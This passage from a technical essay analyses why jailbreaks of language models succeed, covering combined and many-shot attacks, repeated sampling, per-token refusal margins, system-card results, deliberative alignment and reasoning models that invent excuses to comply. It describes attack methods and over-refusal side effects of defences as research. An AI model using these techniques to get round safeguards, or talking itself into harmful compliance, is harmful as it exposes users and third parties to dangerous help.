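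Combining all three changes raised the rate to 56%. If we treat these rates as probabilities, the separate shifts in log-odds add up to about 7.3 nats, which would raise the 3% baseline to 98%. The effects therefore seem to overlap, perhaps because two of the changes act on the same opening words. The calculation is rough, since the baseline represents a single request.

Shida and colleagues attribute the success of combined attacks to mismatched generalization, hypothesizing that combinations are further from anything in the safety data. They may be right, but in the ledger a combination can also win because two partial shifts add up, with no extra failure of generalization. A higher success rate is consistent with both explanations.

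Another weakness in the match between the two accounts is that models learn to follow instructions largely through fine-tuning. A base model would therefore react less to an instruction about how to word its answer, and running it on the same prompt would underestimate e. The evidence has to be measured by its effect on the aligned model.

Role-play also fits poorly. Wei and colleagues explain its success mainly by competing objectives, but Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, role-play attacks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed active. In the ledger, that looks like a smaller c rather than more evidence or weaker recognition. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it on them, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same format. The training had apparently made the format itself a reason to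 refuse.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't remove competing objectives, because RLHF penalises divergence from the base model. The formula for the ideal RLHF solution partly supports this: if the rewards stay the same, a context that supplies 8 nats of evidence in the reference model also supplies 8 nats in the trained one. But even with the penalty, a developer can increase the evidence a context needs by enlarging the reward gap or lowering β.

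The argument about mismatched generalization has clearer experimental support. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of the encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't read them, whereas GPT-4 could read them and often complied. However, the most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. A more capable model can understand more kinds of input, so safety training has more to cover, even though some older weaknesses shrink.

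The two categories remain a hypothesis about training data that outsiders can't inspect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make the categories more precise by relating attacks to the domains of language that training covers.

### Examples, formats and model size

In a many-shot context, the strength of the evidence depends on how relevant the examples are to the final request. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after many examples of harmful answers. The attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination, but when they came from every category of harm except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. Most of the other categories they tested showed the same pattern.

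The diversity of the examples in a jailbreak context can matter more than their similarity to the request. This makes sense if the examples are evidence about what sort of assistant is answering. A hundred answers about discrimination could come from an assistant that makes an exception for that one topic. Answers across many kinds of harm are better evidence that the assistant refuses nothing, and that conclusion also applies to new topics.

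Unfamiliar prompt formats seem to weaken the effect of safety training. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", or translated the dialogue into another language. On the insult task, these changes moved the intercept of the power law but hardly changed its slope. The attacks appeared to become more effective, possibly because the new formats were unlike the safety training data.

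In the ledger, an unfamiliar format lowers c · h, but each example still adds about the same amount of evidence. We can't infer from the change in the intercept how many nats of offset disappeared, because a new layout or language could also change the probability of an insult's exact wording.

Anil and colleagues also combined many-shot prompts with other attacks. Adding a competing-objectives instruction made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tested, as the ledger predicts for two sources of evidence. An optimised suffix made a large difference when the prompt had no examples but much less in long prompts, so it can't add the same number of nats in every context. Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix's effect depends on its exact position, which changes whenever more examples come before it.

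Model size matters too, since the larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from the examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, if each example supplied 50% more evidence, the crossover in the illustrative case would fall from about 31 examples to 16. But a larger model may also get stronger safety training or recognise more kinds of harm, so size alone doesn't determine whether a jailbreak succeeds.

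### Warnings and earlier refusals

Text that favours refusal can offset the evidence from harmful examples, but how much it does so depends heavily on its form. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61% of requests about deception. Anil and colleagues lowered this rate to 54% by placing examples of refusals before the prompt, and to 2% by instead placing a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt. If we treat these rates as probabilities, the refusals lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.3 nats and the warnings by about 4.3.

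A few refusals at the start may have little effect when 205 examples of compliance follow them. The warnings could weaken the examples' influence by telling the model to discount them, and could also favor refusal by drawing attention to possible harm. One warning comes after the examples, close to where the answer begins. Its position may matter, since Chen and colleagues reported a large benefit from a single refusal placed after the user's question.

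The 2% figure comes from attacks that weren't designed to overcome the warning. Anil and colleagues also leave open how much such warnings would interfere with ordinary use. A warning that led a model to treat every long prompt as a likely attack could cause many unnecessary refusals.

A model's earlier refusals in a conversation also act as opposing text, as in the conversation theorem by Wolf and colleagues, so getting a harmful answer can be harder after a refusal than on the first request. This effect lasts only while the refusal remains in the context, so starting a new conversation restores the original log-odds.

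### Repeated attempts

Starting again also gives the user another random draw. If each independent draw has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in k draws is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the running example, p is about 0.04%. Over 1,000 draws, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 33%, although the log-odds on each draw are still −7.8. The chance reaches 50% after about 1,700 draws. If training doubled the deficit to 15.6 nats, reaching 50% would take about 4 million draws.

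When an outcome is rare, sampling k times raises the log-odds of seeing it at least once by about ln k. A thousand samples add about 7 nats, nearly the whole deficit in the example. Under greedy decoding, repeating an identical prompt doesn't help because the output is the same each time, but small changes to the prompt can bring the variation back.

The calculation for one request doesn't give the average success rate across a benchmark when requests differ in their chance of success. Suppose half the requests have a 1% chance of success per draw and the other half have a 0.001% chance. After 1,000 draws per request, nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second half have succeeded at least once, for an average of about 50%. If every request had the average chance, about 0.5%, the success rate would be over 99%.

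In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this effect to explain why failure declines differently for a single request than for a whole benchmark. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole benchmark, however, earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law. When the success rate is high, that quantity is almost equal to the average failure rate.

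Suppose that the density of requests near p = 0 is C · p^(s−1), where C and s are positive constants. Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p, the average failure rate after many attempts is approximately:

∫ e^(−kp) · C · p^(s−1) dp = C · Γ(s) · k^(−s)

The gamma function, Γ(s), is a constant here, so the result is a power law with exponent s. A small share of very resistant requests produces the slow decline. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a lasting power law requires this kind of tail near zero.

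The data included repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. Several commercial models had the required tail and followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B did neither. Every request succeeded against it within the sampling budget, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

In Biroli (2026), *Escaping Alignment*, the power law is only an approximation. Biroli measured each request's barrier, the negative logarithm of its average chance of success per attempt, on small open models. The barriers roughly followed a bell curve, which has too few extremely resistant requests to sustain a power law, so the exponent should keep rising as attempts increase. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred.

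For the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B, Biroli fitted a model to the results of up to 100 attempts and used it to predict the share of requests that would still be unsuccessful after up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.9 for a model that assumes a power-law tail. The measured curves eventually became exponential, but Biroli attributes this to the benchmark's limited size, since the average follows the hardest request once it is the only one left.

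Biroli's results are also some evidence against the constant-offset model, in which training subtracts the same amount from every request's log-odds. The average barrier was 0.7 nats for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.4 for the chat version, while the spread between requests rose from 0.3 to 1.8. Under a constant offset, the spread in log-odds would have stayed the same. Some of the increase, but probably not all, comes from using log-probabilities, which understate differences between requests when success is common. The experiment also set the amount of random variation in the prompts separately for each model, so the barriers aren't strictly comparable.

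The absolute success rates are also uncertain, because human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main AI judge's harmful labels in a sample of answers from a smaller Qwen model. The shape of the curve is more reliable than its level, since Biroli's forecasts also held up with a stricter judge.

### Attacks that take effect at different times

Two attacks with the same success rate can have very different effects on the probabilities within a response. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracks a compliance–refusal margin at each token, calculated as the average of the ten highest logits in a list of compliance words minus the same average for refusal words. The margin is related to the log-odds but differs from them because it uses averages from fixed word lists.

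The experiments tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three types of attack, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. The scale for comparing models sets 0 at the average margin for all the harmful requests under an attack and 1 at the average margin for harmless requests in the same format. The successful attacks have two positions on this scale, one based on the margin just before the first token and the other on the average margin during the response.

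| Model and attack | Success rate | Position before the response | Position during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed template | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, optimised suffix | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 |

Before the response began, successful attacks on both models looked slightly more like harmless requests than the average harmful request did. During the response, this difference grew much larger in Llama but slightly reversed in Mistral. A defence that examines only the first prediction could therefore miss much of what distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones in Llama, although attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on both models.

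Across all the combinations, the average margin over the first five tokens already distinguished successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the margin before the response. In 40% of failed attacks, compared with only 8% of successful ones, the margin favoured compliance at first but favoured refusal on average during the response.

Park and colleagues also tried stopping a response when the margin had not moved towards refusal within five tokens. This cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but had no effect on the multi-turn attacks on any of the four models. The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46% of harmless requests written in the format of an attack. Also requiring a sign of harm before the response reduced that rate to 12.6%.

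The method relies on English word lists and worked less well on Qwen, where the margin often did not track the model's internal refusal signal. Some combinations had only three successful attacks. The evidence that timing varies is stronger than the evidence for any particular model's pattern.

### How well do current models resist?

Developers rarely publish refusal probabilities, so their system cards are used as indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If these rates are treated as probabilities, the log-odds of compliance would have fallen by about 2 nats from Sol to Astra.

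OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes wider tests of Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the released product. One test used a fixed set of prompts from AI attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra had high refusal rates on the set, but the comparison favours Astra because the prompts targeted its predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary, makes the same objection.

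A harder test used attackers that could adapt over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. It did better than earlier models, but according to the commentary, its worst-case results were far from 100% and a determined attacker could still jailbreak the model itself. Repeated attempts would be expected to lower the pass rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 59%. The actual figure depends on how much the difficulty varies between requests.

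OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. The training offset then depends on information about the user as well as on the request.

Claude's system cards likewise report strong results on plain requests and weaker ones in some contexts. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and refused few harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic reports small regressions when testers prefilled a response or supplied a harmful system prompt. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak against claims of authorization it can't verify. Such a claim could lower h by making a harmful request look legitimate.

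These results concern the models' own behaviour. Claude Fable 5 also has external classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it does so in a passage about these safeguards, so this covers the model and its classifiers together and doesn't show that the model would refuse without them. The classifiers also block some harmless requests.

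A filter can greatly reduce the harm that reaches users without changing the model's log-odds. If a model complies with 8.5% of attacks and a filter misses 5% of the harmful answers, about 0.4% get through. This assumes that the filter is no more likely to miss an answer when the attack has fooled the model. Wei and colleagues explain that this assumption can fail because a filter less capable than the model may be unable to read a disguised request that the model understands.

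## What changes when a model reasons before it answers?

Most leading models now write a chain of reasoning, or trace, before the answer the user sees. Their first token no longer begins the reply, so the decision to refuse can come later. The trace also becomes part of the context for the answer. It can lower the log-odds of compliance by stating the real purpose of a disguised request, or raise them by supplying an innocent explanation for a harmful request.

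The chance of compliance becomes an average over all the traces the model might write:

P(comply) = Σ P(trace) × P(comply, given that trace)

A few bad traces can account for most of this average. Suppose 99% of traces leave the log-odds at the running example's −7.8, and 1% contain an excuse that raises them to +2.2. The overall chance of compliance is then 0.94%, more than 20 times the original 0.04%, and 96% of the harmful answers come from the traces with the excuse.

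### Where the decision can fall

A model's refusal could be determined at the start of its reasoning, partway through, or in the transition to the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much refusal depends on the reasoning trace. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five traces for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace varied much less than answers from different traces, so for some prompts the outcome was not fixed before the reasoning began.

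They then took 32 such prompts for each of two models and regenerated the rest of the response from longer and longer beginnings of the trace. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from its much larger R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the trace began with the model trying to work out the answer, and 0.00 when it began with the model noting that someone was asking for that information.

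The outcome settled more gradually in gpt-oss-20b than in the distilled Llama. This may be because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety policies, whereas DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled Llama. But the models also differ in size and in how they were trained to reason.

On most prompts, whether a model refuses may be largely determined before it starts reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token of four models, including gpt-oss-20b. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The first word itself was a poor predictor, and the signal in the activations rose sharply near the end of the prompt. Answers that shared the first 20% of a reasoning trace already tended to agree.

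The two results are compatible. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which different traces led to different outcomes, while Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set that included many clear cases. A probe can also predict the outcome well just because blatant requests usually end in refusal, even if the decision is not yet final.

### Teaching a model to reason about a policy

The idea of training a model to reason over a safety policy comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1. The method has four steps:

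1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and have a model reason and answer. A reward model that can read the policy then filters out poor examples.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy and apply it without seeing it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score the answers.

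Earlier methods used a written policy only to label or score responses, and the model had to infer the rules from those labels and scores. Deliberative alignment gives the model more to learn during supervised fine-tuning than ordinary refusals do, because each example contains a whole assessment that the model has to learn to write.

OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 compares the model with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. On a set of difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 28.7% of the time and o1 8%. On XSTest, GPT-4o answered 92.4% of the harmless prompts and o1 94%. If we treat these rates as probabilities, o1's log-odds of compliance were about 1.5 nats lower for harmful requests and 0.3 nats higher for harmless ones. A stronger general tendency to refuse would have lowered both, so it doesn't fully explain the change.

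OpenAI ran these tests itself, and o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. The pattern also varied with the type of input. On requests that combined text and images, unsafe answers rose from 1% with GPT-4o to 4% with o1, while the share of harmless requests that were answered rose from 48% to 96%.

Reasoning helps most clearly when a prompt hides the harm. OpenAI published a trace in which o1 received an encoded request for help evading the police, decoded it, recognised the attempt to trick it, consulted the policy, and refused. In the ledger, encoding a request lowers h, the recognition of harm. Once the trace contains the request in plain words, h can rise again before the answer begins. GPT-4 had no such step in the tests by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI's trace is a single chosen example, so it shows how the recovery can work but not how often it does.

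### Results from later methods

Researchers have since adapted the idea to smaller open models, with less encouraging results. Ri and colleagues tested six training methods from 2025 and 2026. STAR-1, one of the closest to OpenAI's approach, fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on written policies. ThinkSafe steers a model towards refusal, collects the safety reasoning it writes, and trains the model on that reasoning. RAPO rewards a model when the amount of safety analysis in its reasoning suits the risk of the request.

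The table shows four of the results, with rates again treated as probabilities. The starting rates are high because the harmful requests came from difficult benchmarks.

| Model and added training | Harmful requests answered | Change in log-odds | Harmless requests answered | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 86.9% → 41.0% | −2.3 | 94.0% → 54.5% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | −2.7 | 94.0% → 55.4% | −2.5 |
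| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | −2.4 | 78.8% → 50.1% | −1.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | +1.9 | 55.1% → 85.2% | +1.5 |

For Qwen, the log-odds of complying fell by about as much on harmless requests as on harmful ones. A constant offset would have this effect, whereas a model that reads a policy should learn to distinguish the two kinds of request. Tests of over-refusal typically use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the effect on everyday questions was probably smaller. In gpt-oss-20b, which already had deliberative alignment, fine-tuning on STAR-1 seems to have undone some of that alignment.

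A student model can learn to reason about safety and still give unsafe answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) fine-tuned six small and medium-sized chat models on safety reasoning from seven teacher models. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. They also sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and many requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single try received safe answers more than half the time.

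The students' predictions diverged less from those of the original chat models on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. Unsafe answers could also diverge less because they contain less of the new safety reasoning. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% when the answer chosen from each set of eight was the one whose activations least resembled the original model's, but scores on two general benchmarks also fell, by 8% and 11%.

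Larger reasoning models follow written rules better, but still imperfectly. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 satisfied more safety and behavioural rules than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far smaller model. Even recent frontier models often failed to satisfy both kinds of rule at once.

### A decision in a fixed place

*ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, makes a model's decision easy to locate. Its prompt tells the model to write a line about the user's intent, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when the stated decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows.

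Unlike in ordinary chat models, training changed this model's predictions throughout the assessment, with the largest changes near the decision. The result doesn't represent reasoning models in general, because the developers built the model to produce this structure and turned off Qwen's own reasoning for the measurement. The "untrained" version in the comparison was itself a finished chat model, given the same special prompt.

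The measurement is also indirect. Both versions made predictions along a fixed text, a direct reply from the original chat model with no assessment or decision in it. The decision's position came from the trained model's own responses, so the peak falls where a decision would normally appear, in a text that doesn't contain one.

Overwriting the model's stated decision gives stronger evidence that the decision affects the reply. On 104 attack turns held out from training, forcing the untrained model to state that it would refuse made every reply safe. Forcing it to state that it would comply made its replies much less safe. The trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones even when forced to state that they would comply, so training had also affected the reply itself.

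Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, an average of 59.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were safe with no changes, 66.3% with the special prompt and 90.4% after training. The log-odds of an unsafe response fell by about 0.3 nats with the prompt and a further 1.6 with training. However, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts roughly doubled, from 10% to 20.4%.

### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

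Without a structure like this, a model may identify a request as harmful throughout its reasoning and then comply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers, using the last layer's activations at the final token. They then applied the probe at every token of the prompt and reasoning to get a refusal score between 0 and 1 for each.

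In several poorly aligned models, including the R1-distilled Llama and Qwen, the score rose, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens of the reasoning, which are mostly the fixed markers that close it. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe's examples of refusals all concerned harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers didn't, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing can occur separately in chat models. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a similar separation on 20 unsafe clinical requests. Signs of concern appeared in the model's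 internal states whether it refused or complied, but a refusal stance appeared during generation in all 14 refusals and in none of the six compliant cases.

Interventions support the idea that something suppresses refusal at the end. Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the refusal score at the drop. When they switched off the 3% of heads that lowered it most, attack success fell below 10%. Switching off more heads risked making the text incoherent.

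They also used the size of the drop to select training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, they chose the 700 with the largest drops:

| Model and test | Before | After 700 examples | After all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, JailbreakBench | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
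| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. Training on the small set produced most of the improvement, but attacks still succeeded two to six times as often as after full training.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each token's activations in the same two models pointed along refusal directions taken from related chat models. The signal fell sharply at the first generated token, where the trace begins, and fell much more in Llama than in the 7B Qwen. Part of this drop may be due to format, because at that token a chat model is about to write "I cannot", while the reasoning models nearly always write "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse.

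The opening still affects the outcome. Forcing a single safety-related first token cut attack success on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 37.4% to 4.5% in Llama and from 49.2% to 20.1% in Qwen. The log-odds of a successful attack fell by about 2.5 and 1.3 nats, respectively. The early and late drops can therefore both be part of the explanation, since in the same models a moderate push towards refusal at either point was enough to prevent many harmful answers.

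### Reasoning as evidence for either side

Turning reasoning on does not consistently make models safer. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

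A reasoning trace that favours refusal can make the refusal harder to reverse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of the R1-distilled Llama towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals with the original trace in place and 70% with it removed, which suggests that the trace provided about 1.3 nats of evidence for refusal. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, 94% of refusals reversed. The new trace retained 48% of that effect after the steering stopped, so the text itself had become evidence for compliance.

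A model can also write such evidence without outside interference. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examined models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%, a rise in log-odds of at least 3.3 nats. In 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, the reasoning trace contained a justification the user had never offered, such as that the user might be a security professional or writing fiction.

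When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe, and more than 85% of the traces with invented justifications also included an acknowledgment of the harm. In one model, s1.1-7B, after these justifications the internal signal for harmfulness weakened and the signal for compliance grew. Strengthening the harmfulness signal could restore the refusal.

The invented context explains at most part of the rise, because s1.1-7B already leaned towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Its training on puzzles and science problems had evidently weakened the safety offset as well. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to that training produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. The model could still recognize harm, so the added examples probably only had to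 teach it to refuse again when it did.
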